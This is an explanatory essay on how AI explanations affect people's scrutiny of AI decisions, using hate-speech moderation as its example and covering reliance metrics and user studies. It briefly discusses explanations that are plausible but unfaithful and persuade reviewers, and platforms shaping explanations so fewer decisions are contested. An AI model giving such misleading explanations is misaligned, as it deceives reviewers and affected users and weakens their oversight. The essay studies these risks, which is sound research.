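# Do detailed explanations make people more critical of AI decisions, and when is that desirable?

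## What an AI explanation is, and what it means to be critical of one

An AI explanation is any information given with an AI system's decision about how the system reached it or why it is right. Lenders use such systems to approve or reject loans, employers to pick applicants for interview, and social media platforms to find posts that break their rules. People who read an explanation may question the decision more, accept it more readily, or get better at telling right decisions from wrong ones. An explanation can have one of these effects without the others.

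Suppose a social media user posts "Don't be such a sissy, get on" under a friend's photo of a roller coaster, and the platform's AI flags the post as hate speech. A reviewer, a person who checks AI decisions and can change them, sees the flag and a reason for it. The user gets a notice that the platform has hidden the post, also with a reason. The flag is debatable. In *Explain the Flag*, Liartis, Kaldeli and colleagues (2026) discuss a Greek word for "sissy" and count it as derogatory towards gay men even when a speaker uses it against a friend for some other reason. They also point out that communities reclaim words that others have used against them. The user and the friend might both be gay and have called each other this for years, but the post doesn't show that.

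The system that Liartis and colleagues built checks posts in two passes and gives a reason when it flags one. In the first pass, software searches the post for words from a curated list of derogatory terms, 3,904 of them in English, drawn from Wiktionary. A language model then reads the post with a description of the matched word, decides whether the writer used it offensively, and explains why. In the second pass, the model judges, without the word list, whether the post attacks anyone for their identity. Either pass can flag the post, and if both do, the model merges their reasons into a single text.

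### Kinds of explanation

A written reason is only one option. For the roller-coaster post, the reviewer's screen could show any of these:

| Kind | What appears beside the post |
|---|---|
| Highlighted words | The word "sissy" in colour |
| Confidence score | "Hate speech: 81%" |
| Rationale | "The post uses a term that demeans gay men by equating them with weakness." |
| Reasoning trace | "The writer wants a friend to get on a ride. 'Sissy' can mean coward. It is also a slur against gay men. The tone is friendly, but the term is derogatory either way. Flag." |
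| Counterfactual | "With 'coward' in place of 'sissy', the system would not have flagged this post." |
| Evidence display | A dictionary entry for "sissy", the earlier messages between the two users and the platform's rule on slurs, with no verdict |

Highlighting entered hate speech research with *HateXplain* (2020), a collection of posts in which human annotators marked the words that supported their label. *HateXplain* uses "rationale" for the marked words, though for language models the term more often means an argument in ordinary sentences, as in the table. A highlight shows which words support the label, but readers have to work out why. They may also disagree about which words support it. Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *Disagreeing Rationales* that annotators who choose the same label for a post can mark different words.

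A rationale gives the reader an argument for the decision. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) distinguishes systems that predict first and then write a rationale, systems that write a rationale and draw the answer from it, and systems that learn to produce both together. A rationale written after a decision cannot have contributed to it. A reasoning trace comes before the answer, and a platform can show it in full or as a summary. But chain-of-thought prompting, the technique behind it, was developed mainly to improve models' answers, not to inform readers.

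Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, write that information about a model's uncertainty, such as a confidence score, "is not really an explanation", though it can help someone argue that a decision should be overturned. NIST, the US standards institute, describes explanations more broadly, as "accompanying evidence or reason(s)" for an AI system's outputs or processes. That wording could include an evidence display, which contains neither the AI's verdict nor its argument.

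*Record Sufficiency* (2026) reserves "explanation" for an account of how a decision came about and uses "justification" for reasons that make it acceptable. "The system matched a word on its list" is an explanation. "The platform bans slurs against gay people" is a justification, and it would be true even if the system had picked the post by accident. In everyday usage, "explanation" covers both, and most rationales include both, sometimes in the same sentence.

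"Detailed" is just as loose a term, because an explanation can be longer, more technical, or more specific to the case, and studies vary different things under that one word. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes a 2018 user study in which Narayanan and others looked at the size of an explanation, the repetition of variables in it and the number of separate chunks a reader had to take in. NIST addresses technical depth, suggesting that a doctor may want to know why a machine recommends a treatment, while the patient may need less technical detail and more about what it means for their life. In *Explainability and Hate Speech*, Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024) compared generic explanations with structured ones for working moderators, which is closer to a difference in specificity. Length and specificity can vary independently.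 The platform could paste a long essay on the history of anti-gay slurs unchanged under a thousand other posts, whereas "Flagged for 'sissy', said to a friend" is seven words long and fits very few.

### Trust, reliance and doubt

Trust is an attitude, while reliance is a behaviour. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes trust as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party, and reliance as acting on that party's advice. The two often occur together, but *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) notes that a person may have little trust in a system and still have to rely on it. For example, a reviewer with a long queue might think poorly of the AI and confirm its flags anyway. The reviewer's clicks would show high reliance, even though a questionnaire would show low trust.

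Being critical of an AI decision can also mean two different things. Scrutiny is the effort a person puts into checking whether the decision is right, as when a reviewer reads the flag, opens the thread and looks up the rule before deciding. Skepticism is a general readiness to doubt or reject AI decisions, whether or not they are right, as when a reviewer who has concluded that the AI is oversensitive clears most flags on sight. Someone who looked only at how often each reviewer disagreed with the AI might mistake the skeptical reviewer for the more careful one.

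In *Healthy distrust in AI systems*, Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues (2025) discuss a similar distinction drawn by the psychologist Mayo. People in a distrustful frame of mind consider more alternatives, but they also tend to disbelieve things that are true. Mayo prefers a pause before accepting or rejecting anything, with accuracy as the goal. But the pause helps only people who know enough to judge, and those who turn to an AI for advice often don't. *The Importance of Distrust in AI* (2023) argues for a warranted critical stance towards the AI's outputs without outright distrust of using it. Paaßen and colleagues defend distrust more strongly. They argue that if a health insurer scores its customers' risk of illness in order to raise their premiums, a customer has grounds for distrust even when independent agencies have certified the system, because the insurer gains from high scores.

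In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) use "skepticism" more narrowly, to mean recognising that a particular response may be inaccurate or need checking. They distinguish it from verification, the act of checking, which a person can attempt without finding the error. Someone may sense that an answer needs checking and use it anyway, or reject it without finding anything wrong. They also distinguish between sources of doubt. A reviewer might doubt the roller-coaster flag because the rationale doesn't fit the post, or because the AI is known to handle slang badly.

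None of this shows whether the person was right to accept or reject the AI's decision. Overreliance is accepting a wrong decision, and underreliance is rejecting a correct one. Appropriate reliance means accepting correct decisions and rejecting wrong ones, and Raees and Papangelis add that it must rest on an ability to tell them apart. By that standard, a person who accepts every decision from a very accurate system is merely complying, even though most of their choices are correct.

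A person overrides the AI when they go against its decision. Discrimination, in the statistical sense, is how well a person's overrides separate wrong AI decisions from right ones. The override threshold is how much doubt the person needs before overriding. A reviewer who becomes more skeptical lowers this threshold and overrides more AI decisions, both wrong and right, which does not by itself improve discrimination.

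These definitions assume a right answer, but the right answer for the roller-coaster post depends on the standard used. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) uses two standards, both taken from the decision maker's own principles. A decision is epistemically correct if the recorded information warrants it, given the risk of error the decision maker has chosen to accept. It is normatively correct if it matches the fact the decision maker cares about. Suppose the platform exempts reclaimed slurs. The flag may be epistemically correct based on the text alone, but it is normatively incorrect because the two friends were joking in a way the rule allows. A reviewer who upholds the flag has therefore overrelied on the AI if the friendship counts, but has done nothing wrong if only the text counts. Someone could also reject the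 platform's rule itself, which would be a separate dispute.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it describes what actually caused the AI's output, and plausible if people find it convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, drew this distinction for language technology and complained that researchers kept conflating the two. According to the rationale in the table, the post demeans gay men by equating them with weakness. But the system may flag any post containing "sissy", even one that quotes the word to object to it. If so, the rationale is plausible but unfaithful, because the equation with weakness played no part in the decision.

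Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people can't judge by reading an explanation whether it is faithful to how the model reached its answer, since anyone who already understood the model would not need the explanation. Better decisions by users don't prove faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users find the highlighted words more convincing and so do better at their task, even though none of the highlights reflect how the model reached its answer.

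A real test of an explanation's faithfulness has to change the input or the model. For highlighted words, researchers delete them and measure how far the model's confidence in its label drops, or keep only those words and check whether the confidence holds. Muscato and colleagues use both measures, which they call comprehensiveness and sufficiency. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes a cruder check, in which researchers randomise the model's weights. If the method still gives the same explanation, it explains nothing about that model. Explanations from language models can fail tests of this kind. Jacovi and Goldberg don't expect any method to be perfectly faithful, because an explanation simplifies and so loses information. They propose asking whether an explanation is faithful enough for its intended use.

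An explanation can also be faithful when the decision is wrong. It may then look silly, which helps a reviewer see that the AI reacted to one word and clear the flag. A plausible but unfaithful explanation hides the same mistake. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that such an explanation may be the worst kind when a judge reads a model's forecast of reoffending and believes the attached reasons show how the model produced it.

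### The reviewer and the author

*Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation* (2023) calls explanations crucial for both moderators and users, but the two are in very different positions. A moderator reviews many posts, knows the rules and can override the AI. *HateBuffer* (2025) cites X's 2024 transparency report, which says the company handled only 0.25% of posts flagged for hate speech automatically and needed human moderators for the vast majority. The post's author is an affected user, meaning someone about whom, or about whose content, the AI makes a decision. The author is concerned with one post and knows who the friend is, which the reviewer doesn't, but can only accept or contest the decision, not change it.

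Article 17 of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (European Parliament and Council, 2022) requires hosting services to send affected users a "clear and specific statement of reasons" when they remove, disable or demote content as illegal or against their terms.

How useful an explanation is to the author depends partly on whether they think the decision was correct. Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish recourse, where someone accepts the decision as correct and wants to know what to change, from contestability, where someone thinks it is wrong and wants evidence against it. The counterfactual in the table serves recourse very well, because it shows that the author can write "coward" next time. It offers little to an author who thinks the joke was harmless and wants to know whether anyone looked at the earlier messages. Huang and Grote describe recourse as cooperative and contestation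 as adversarial. In their account, evidence used to contest a decision need only show a serious possibility of error, enough to trigger a review. They assume full automation for simplicity, but concede that if a human reviewer were involved, the author would also have to find out how that person used the AI's recommendation. Moderation often involves such a reviewer.

Because explanation is partly adversarial, platforms have a motive to choose their reasons carefully. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) warns that a decision maker can in theory shape an explanation so that fewer people contest the decision. A platform could do this with counterfactuals without lying, since many are true of the same decision and it could pick the one that suits it. Paaßen and colleagues, following the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, say that whoever chooses to use an AI takes a risk, while for the people it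 judges, the AI is a danger that comes from outside. On this view, it makes little sense to ask those people to trust the AI.

### Catching errors or winning agreement

People have long hoped that explanations would let them use common sense to judge AI decisions. Freiesleben and colleagues trace this hope to Selbst and Barocas, who argued that people could compare an explanation with their own intuitions. If an explanation shows that asking for a larger loan raised an applicant's chance of approval, the applicant can tell that something is wrong without knowing any statistics. (Freiesleben and colleagues think this gives only weak grounds for overturning that applicant's own rejection, because the error may lie in how the model treats similar cases.) Similarly, in moderation, if the highlight fell on "get on", the reviewer would need no training to see that the AI had made a mistake.

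The rival worry is that explanations persuade. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines a plausible explanation as one that is convincing about the model's prediction, whether or not the model was correct, and concludes that pursuing plausibility in AI explanations is an ethical issue. Sun fears that unfaithful explanations give people unjustified confidence in a model's output. Blanchard and colleagues are concerned about the effort of checking an answer. Sources reduce that effort, while an explanation may make the answer feel complete without making it easier to evaluate.

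Much depends on what the reviewer does when the flag is wrong but the rationale reads well. The reviewer might notice that the rationale leaves out who is talking to whom, open the thread, and restore the post. Or the reviewer might read a sensible sentence about a term that demeans gay men, agree with it, and move on to the next post.

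## Telling better judgement from mere doubt

Researchers can't tell from the number of overrides whether an explanation has made reviewers better at spotting mistakes or merely more skeptical. They also have to check which of the AI's decisions were wrong.

### Counting both kinds of error

Each flag ends in one of four ways:

| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer overrides |
|---|---|---|
| AI is right | Correct outcome | Underreliance |
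| AI is wrong | Overreliance | Correct outcome |

The overreliance rate is the share of wrong AI decisions that people accept, and the underreliance rate is the share of right ones that they override. Most of an accurate AI's decisions are right, so even a low underreliance rate can add up to many mistakes.

In the following invented example, three groups of reviewers check the same 100 flags, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong.

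| | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides of right flags | 10 | 21 | 8 |
| Overrides of wrong flags | 8 | 12 | 14 |
| Underreliance rate | 12.5% | 26% | 10% |
| Overreliance rate | 60% | 40% | 30% |
| Correct outcomes | 78 | 71 | 86 |

Group B overrides the most flags, 33, and has the fewest correct outcomes. It catches four more of the AI's mistakes than Group A does, but it also reverses eleven more flags that were right. Someone who accepted every flag without reading a single post would score 80, which beats both groups. Starting from that 80, each override of a wrong flag adds a correct outcome and each override of a right flag takes one away. Overriding therefore pays only if more than half of the overrides fall on wrong flags, as 14 of Group C's 22 do. (This treats all errors as equally bad, which a platform may not.)

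### Discrimination and the override threshold

Group B's reviewers are about as good as Group A's at telling right flags from wrong ones, even though Group B looks worse. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise, shows this.

Suppose every flag leaves the reviewer with some amount of doubt. Wrong flags raise more doubt on average, but some look fine, and some right flags look dubious. The doubts therefore form two overlapping bell curves, one for right flags and one for wrong flags. The reviewer overrides any flag whose doubt exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more mistakes but also reverses more right flags, because the curves stay where they are. To catch more mistakes without reversing more right flags, the reviewer needs something that moves the curves apart, such as a reason that makes the AI's mistakes look odd.

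The distance between the centres of the two curves is called d′ ("d-prime") and measures discrimination. The position of the threshold is called the criterion, c. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which applies the theory to people checking AI-assisted work, gives the standard formulas:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The hit rate, H, is the share of wrong flags that the reviewer overrides, and the false-alarm rate, F, is the share of right flags that the reviewer overrides. The function z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A reviewer with a d′ of 0 can't tell right flags from wrong ones. A reviewer with a higher c needs more doubt before overriding a flag.

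| | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.40 | 0.125 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Group B | 0.60 | 0.26 | 0.89 | 0.19 |
| Group C | 0.70 | 0.10 | 1.81 | 0.38 |

For Group A, z(0.40) is −0.25 and z(0.125) is −1.15, which gives a d′ of 0.90. Group B has almost the same d′ and differs only in its lower threshold. An explanation that made Group A's reviewers perform like Group B's would have made them more skeptical without improving their judgement. If it had made them perform like Group C's instead, their d′ would have doubled with only four more overrides.

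With discrimination this weak (a d′ of 0.9) and an AI this accurate, human review adds almost nothing, however skeptical the reviewers are. Under the same model, Group A would do best by overriding about five flags, roughly three of them wrong and two right, and would finish with 81 correct outcomes.

The formulas assume two bell curves of equal width, and they fail if a rate is exactly 0 or 1, because z is then infinite. Such rates are common when each person sees only a few wrong decisions. According to *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, the usual correction is to add a half to each count and one to each total. A reviewer who catches four out of four wrong flags then has a hit rate of 4.5/5, or 0.9.

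In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), Mishra, Holstein and colleagues asked 240 people whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable, with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Participants who saw only the AI's verdict decided correctly in 61.8% of cases, compared with 63.9% for those who also saw a written explanation. Another group also saw separate verdicts based on the photos and on the technical data, each with its own explanation, and decided correctly in 66.9% of cases.

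That apparent improvement in judgement came mostly from people agreeing with the AI more, which helped because it was usually right. The published percentages give a d′ of about 0.30, 0.33 and 0.38 for these groups, which is low throughout, while c rises from 0.31 to 0.42 and then 0.56. The share of wrong advice that people overrode fell from 43.8% with the bare verdict to 35.4% with everything on screen. Mishra and colleagues found no detectable difference between the effects of explanations on acceptance of right and wrong advice. None of the groups matched the 75% they would have scored by always agreeing.

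People can also change how much evidence they require without becoming more or less accurate. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) had 290 people judge whether sets of 16 words contained a given theme, some with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. The signal in their analysis is the theme, so d′ measures skill at the task and c measures how much evidence people needed to say yes. Neither accuracy nor d′ differed significantly between people with and without AI recommendations. But those who received recommendations needed less evidence to say yes, and the drop was largest when the AI added explanations and uncertainty cues. If moderators reacted this way, they could hide more innocent posts and miss fewer slurs without changing the platform's accuracy figures.

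### How much people rely and how well they decide

Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, argue that researchers need to report reliance and decision quality separately, because neither determines the other. In their example, an AI is right in seven cases out of ten and a person overrides it three times. If those overrides fall on the three wrong recommendations, all ten decisions are correct. If they fall on three right ones, only four are. A study that reported only the number of overrides would not distinguish these two outcomes.

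The same gain in accuracy can come from people accepting more of an AI's advice or less of it. Schoeffer and colleagues imagine two kinds of explanation that both raise accuracy from 50% to 60% with the same AI. One lowers acceptance of the AI's advice from 50% to 30%, and the other raises it to 90%. With the second, every remaining override is a mistake, yet the two explanations would look equally good in a study that reported only accuracy.

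They also show that reviewers who override the AI too often can't beat it. In the 100-flag example, anyone who overrides more than 40 can't exceed 80 correct outcomes, since at most 20 of the overrides can be justified. Reviewers who override only a few recommendations can beat the AI by luck. If seven of ten recommendations are right, someone who overrides three at random has an 18% chance of doing better than the AI. Outperforming the AI in a small trial is therefore weak evidence of skill.

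Schoeffer and colleagues propose a score for the quality of reliance, Q, which measures where a person's accuracy falls between the worst and the best possible for their number of overrides. With 18 overrides, Group A could have got from 62 to 98 correct outcomes, so its 78 gives a Q of 0.44. Group B gets 0.60 and Group C 0.70. Group B thus scores well above Group A on Q, although the two are level on d′. But Q depends on the number of overrides even when people choose them at random. Random overriding would score 0.20 at Group A's rate and 0.33 at Group B's. d′ is therefore the safer measure of whether reviewers have become better judges or only more doubtful.

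### What people thought before they saw the advice

A reviewer who accepts a correct flag might have hidden the post anyway. Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures in 2023 to separate the AI's influence from mere agreement, and Raees and Papangelis describe them in their review. Both measures require people to decide alone first, then see the AI's advice and decide again.

Relative AI reliance = cases where a person was wrong at first and switched to the AI's right answer ÷ all cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right

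Relative self-reliance = cases where a person was right at first and kept that answer against wrong advice ÷ all cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong

An ideal decision maker would score 1 on both. A related approach, technology dominance, also compares first and final decisions. It uses odds ratios to measure whether the AI leads people to better or worse answers, according to *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024).

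*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) estimates the same two proportions from ten datasets with over 41,000 human decisions, on tasks ranging from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting fake hotel reviews. When people were wrong at first and the AI was right, they took its advice in 34% of cases. When they were right at first and the AI was wrong, they kept their own answer in 80% of cases. The 80% alone doesn't show good judgement, because people mostly kept their answer whoever was right. If a hit means taking right advice, as in the paper's signal detection model, these rates give a d′ of only about 0.4.

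This design leaves out every case in which the person and the AI agree at first. Suppose a reviewer reads "sissy" as a slur, sees from a clumsy explanation that the AI reacted to that one word, then reconsiders and restores the post. The explanation has prevented an error that both would have made, but neither measure includes this benefit. Schoeffer and colleagues add that people may stick to an answer once they have given it, and that in many real jobs nobody decides alone before seeing the AI's advice. In their reanalysis of an image-classification experiment by Tejeda and others, people who had to answer before seeing the advice accepted less of it and were less accurate than people who saw it from the start.

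### Comparing people with an ideal decision maker

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that the usual definition of appropriate reliance mixes up two problems. People may misjudge how often the AI is right overall, or they may fail to see which particular answers to trust. The definition also gives a mistake on a near toss-up the same weight as an obvious blunder.

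They define reliance as the probability that a person sides with the AI when its answer differs from the person's own. They then work out four scores:

- the baseline, which is the better result of always following the AI or always following the person's first answer
- the benchmark, which an ideal decision maker would reach by choosing the better bet of the two answers in each case
- the best score that this ideal decision maker could reach while siding with the AI exactly as often as the real person did
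- the real person's score

The distance from the baseline to the benchmark is the most that combining the person's judgement with the AI's could gain. Reliance loss is the share of that distance people lose by siding with the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss is the share they lose by siding with it in the wrong cases. For example, if the baseline were 80, the benchmark 90, the best possible score at the person's own rate of siding with the AI 88, and the person's actual score 82, reliance loss would be (90 − 88)/10, or 0.2, and discrimination loss would be (88 − 82)/10, or 0.6.

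Guo and colleagues applied this to a 2021 experiment by Bansal and others, in which people answered law school admission questions with AI help. Explanations had not improved results, and Bansal and others suspected that they had made people rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues found that people did side with the AI too often, but that this barely hurt their results. Nearly all the loss came from siding with it on the wrong questions, so a general warning to trust the AI less would have helped very little. Their method of estimating the benchmark tends to set it too high, which would exaggerate discrimination loss, but a more cautious estimate led them to the same conclusions.

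Their framework can also identify studies that had little chance of showing good judgement. In a 2019 experiment by Lai and Tan on fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 87% of the time and unaided people 51%. Even an ideal decision maker would have gained only slightly from consulting the human answers.

### What studies measure

Researchers have not settled on one of these approaches. In their April 2026 review, Raees and Papangelis examined 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance through behaviour. Ten measured it from people's final decisions alone, ten used Schemmer and colleagues' approach, and two looked at technology dominance. Sixteen reported accuracy. Thirteen reported overreliance but only eight reported underreliance, so in many of the experiments researchers could have mistaken a rise in doubt for an improvement. The review left out studies that reported only accuracy,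 agreement with the AI or changes of mind, so the wider literature probably measures judgement less well.

Measures with the same name can be calculated differently. Raees and Papangelis give a formula for overreliance that divides by all cases of initial disagreement, including those where the AI was right. In Berger and colleagues' data, people followed 20% of the wrong advice that contradicted a correct first answer. Raees and Papangelis's formula would put their overreliance at about 8%.

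Twenty of the 22 experiments recruited lay people or crowd workers, seven only simulated the AI, and twenty included a two-step design. These conditions are quite different from those of a trained moderator who sees the post and the flag together.

Many studies also ask people how much they trust the AI, which is easier than establishing whether each decision was right. But their answers predict behaviour only moderately. Sun found a correlation of 0.43 between how far participants said they relied on an AI system and how often they followed its recommendations, so the self-reports accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. Schoeffer and colleagues note that trust concerns the whole system and builds up over time, whereas people decide case by case whether to follow it. Time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence also influence those decisions. Raees and Papangelis add that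 people may report high trust in a system just because it agrees with them. A trust score could at best indicate someone's override threshold, so Groups A and B might answer a questionnaire very differently even though they are equally good at finding the AI's mistakes.

### Long series of trials

Participants in these experiments often judge dozens of cases in a row and may stop paying attention. To test this, Zhang, Tong and colleagues, in *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?* (2023), asked 47 people to work out the occupations of 50 people from short biographies, with help from an AI that made exactly one mistake in every block of five biographies. Among participants who did all 50 in one sitting, the fitted trend in overreliance rose from about 47% in the first block to 60% in the last, while the time they spent on each biography fell from about 24 seconds to 10.

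If fatigue were the cause, breaks should have helped. Zhang and colleagues had other participants do five biographies at a time, with at least an hour between sessions, but they overrelied no less overall. Their overreliance fell slightly over the series if they saw no explanations and rose if they did, but Zhang and colleagues treat this difference with caution because the sample was so small. Participants also complained about the number of sessions, so the breaks may not have made the work less tiring. Alternatively, people may come to trust an AI that is usually right, even with breaks between tasks.

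A study with 50 trials may report more overreliance than one with ten, even if the AI and its explanations are the same. Zhang and colleagues worry that long series of trials are unlike many real decisions, but they may be realistic for moderators who work through a queue of flags all day.

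## How detail can make people more critical

If the system flags the roller-coaster post as "hate speech" with no explanation, a reviewer can doubt the verdict but has no stated reasoning to question. A longer explanation adds claims about the post, the rule and the system, any of which might look wrong. It also takes longer to read and may be hard to follow. Experiments since 2016 have linked detail to more critical attitudes, but most measured trust or agreement, and few checked whether the decisions people doubted more were actually wrong.

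### Exposed errors and crude methods

Springer and Whittaker (2018), in *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart*, built a tool called the E-meter, which estimates how positive or negative a piece of writing is and shows the result on a dial. It uses a crude linear model that gives each of 600 words a positive or negative weight and adds up the weights, ignoring context. Its estimates differ from people's own mood ratings by an average of about 16 points out of 100. One version showed only the dial, while the other also coloured each word green, orange or red according to its weight, which revealed nearly everything the model did.

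In a first study, 12 students thought aloud while they wrote about an emotional experience. Some who saw only the dial had little idea how it worked, and one wondered whether it was responding to tone of voice. The coloured words cleared up much of this confusion. One student saw that the tool had treated a friend's arrest as partly good news because of the words "my best friend", and became more forgiving of the mistake. But another had assumed that the tool compared the numbers of positive and negative words, and thought less of it because the colours didn't fit this theory.

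Springer and Whittaker then had 41 people recruited online use one of the two versions and rate its accuracy. They compared these ratings with the gap between the dial's reading and the writer's own view of the text. Among people who saw only the dial, perceived accuracy fell steeply as the gap grew (a correlation of −0.90). Among those who saw the coloured words, there was no clear relationship (−0.18). In the fitted model, the colours lowered perceived accuracy by about 1.4 points when the dial matched the writer's view exactly, and raised it when the two were more than about 1.3 points apart.

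Participants' comments suggest why. One had written "I was not thrilled" and saw the tool count "thrilled" as very positive. Others complained that it ignored context. But people who thought the overall reading was wrong could see that the tool had at least rated many of the words sensibly.

Writers know their own feelings better than the tool does, so a large gap between their view and the tool's reading is a fair sign that the tool is wrong. By that standard, detail had the wrong effect, making people more critical of good readings and more forgiving of bad ones. But they were right to doubt the method, because a tool that counts "not thrilled" as happy will make mistakes, even if its total for one text happens to be right. Similarly, a moderator who learns from highlighted words that a system reacts to "sissy" in any context can use that to judge later flags, but still doesn't know whether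 the current flag is wrong.

In *Progressive Disclosure* (Springer and Whittaker, 2018), 100 people tried both versions. They expected the one with coloured words to perform better, but changed their minds after using it. Springer and Whittaker suggest that the colours distracted people and undermined their rough theories of how the tool worked. They propose starting with simplified feedback that hides potential errors and revealing more later. In a 2020 article that extended this work to four studies, they found that people were more likely to consult the detail while still working out how the system worked.

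Hiding errors may suit a consumer app whose maker wants people to keep using it, but it makes less sense for a reviewer whose job is to find errors. Springer and Whittaker themselves say that users such as doctors may need to question a system's predictions.

### Something to disagree with

Even when an explanation reveals no obvious mistake, it gives people a reason they can reject. Someone might accept an unexplained flag on the roller-coaster post, assuming that the system had grounds for it, but reject the explanation that the post demeans gay men by equating them with weakness. They might think "sissy" just meant "coward" here.

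This may have happened in a 2024 experiment that Bezzaoui, Stein and colleagues (2025) report in *Explainable AI for online disinformation detection*. They showed 344 people an online discussion about new vaccine technologies, in which an AI had flagged two of six comments as disinformation. One group saw only the flags. A second could click "Read more" to see which features of a comment had led to the flag and why they suggested disinformation. A third got the same explanation with a confidence score.

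On a seven-point scale, median agreement with the flags was 6 in the group that saw neither an explanation nor a score, and 5 in the other two. Median trust was also lower with the explanation (4.58) and with the explanation and score (4.67) than with neither (5.17). After Bezzaoui and colleagues allowed for age, gender, general willingness to trust and other traits, the fall in agreement was still statistically significant, but the fall in trust was not.

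Bezzaoui and colleagues suggest that the explanations may have led people to examine the flags more critically, or may have overloaded people and made them uncertain. If people were badly confused, they should have rated the system as harder to understand, but the median understandability rating was 5 in all three groups. This makes it somewhat more likely that people disagreed with the stated reasons, although the study didn't test this directly.

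The study didn't compare how people reacted to correct and incorrect flags. If both flags were correct, the explanations made people worse at judging them. Bezzaoui and colleagues say that closer scrutiny can be good where critical engagement is desirable, but may conflict with the aim of making people trust a disinformation detector.

Schmidt and others reported a similar problem in 2020. In their experiment, people classified texts with help from a machine-learning tool, and giving them more information about the tool's predictions could reduce their trust in it.

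An explanation with no basis in the AI's workings ought to be especially easy to reject. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023) tested this in *My, my, how can I resist you?* using what they call "bogus explanations". They asked 80 people whether each of ten old Eurovision Song Contest entries had finished first or last. Participants then saw predictions from a pretend AI, set up to be right half the time, and could change their answers. Half of the participants also saw an explanation with each prediction, which ChatGPT had written around a randomly chosen line of the lyrics.

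People who saw explanations seemed more critical of the AI and less likely to follow it than people who saw only predictions. Seven of the 40 people in the explanation group switched to the AI's answer at least once, compared with ten of the 40 in the other group. The explanation group was also more pessimistic about the AI's chances of picking the next Eurovision winner. Yet it reported more trust in the AI, with a median score of −0.22 against −0.55 on a scale from −2 to 2.

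These results are weak evidence that bogus explanations make people critical. None of the differences was statistically significant, and only 31 people completed the trust questionnaire. By chance, the people in the explanation group had also spent longer on their first answers and got more of them right (70% against 63%) before seeing anything from the AI, so they had better reason to stick to those answers.

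The experiment measured whether people rejected wrong advice rather than correct advice. When the AI wrongly contradicted a correct answer, people switched 7% of the time with explanations and 9% without. When it rightly contradicted a wrong answer, they switched 11% of the time with or without explanations. The small difference is in the desirable direction, but it is based on very few switches. Participants also don't seem to have noticed flaws in the explanations. Some explanations praised the singer's delivery, which the AI could not have known about from the artist, country and lyrics, and nobody pointed this out.

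A larger experiment by the same team, this time with explanations of what had influenced the AI's predictions, found the opposite effect on behaviour. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) analysed 283 people's predictions of whether university students would drop out, made with advice from an AI that was right 73% of the time. Written explanations made people more likely to switch to the AI's answer, especially if they had no previous experience with AI. Although the explanations gave them something to disagree with, these inexperienced participants switched in 77% of cases when the AI was right and they were wrong, and in 73% of cases when the AI was wrong and they were right.

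### Too much to take in

People may also react badly to an explanation because it takes effort to understand. In Ferguson, Franklin and Lagnado's *Explanations that backfire* (2022), 573 people judged an AI that either decided which patients to treat first or predicted whether offenders would reoffend. They got either no explanation or one that was opaque, simple or detailed. The opaque explanation reduced trust and understanding. The simple explanation had stronger effects on both than the detailed one.

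Ferguson and colleagues discuss this result in terms of information overload, where people receive more information than they can process. The level of explanation did not affect how fair people thought the AI was. Since the experiment measured opinions and not whether people detected errors, it can't show whether anyone's lower trust was deserved.

How much detail is too much depends on the reader. *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025) reports that people valued detail but that excessive text or numbers often tired and confused them. Experts tended to value technical information and indicators of reliability, while novices responded better to stories and examples. A moderator who knows the platform's rules could probably use a more technical explanation than the post's author could.

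Overload doesn't always make people more critical. Longer explanations can raise acceptance up to a point, and a reader who can't follow all the detail may assume that the system is thorough. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, tested an extreme case with a model that predicted whether law graduates would pass the bar exam. It predicted that every Black man would fail and everyone else would pass.

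The 83 participants each judged eight candidates. One group saw each candidate's profile, the model's prediction and a little about where the model came from. Another also saw statistics about the model's accuracy. A third saw all of this plus charts of the candidate's scores and short profiles of similar candidates. The information was correct but did not reveal the rule the model used.

People who saw all the information agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% in the other two groups. Their overreliance rate was also higher (89.3% against 75.3%). In the group with the least information, 12 of 28 people mentioned a problem with race or gender, a larger share than in either other group. Here extra detail reduced doubt that people had good reason to feel. Correll and colleagues suggest that the irrelevant information either soothed participants or numbed them because there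 was so much of it.

### Disappointed expectations

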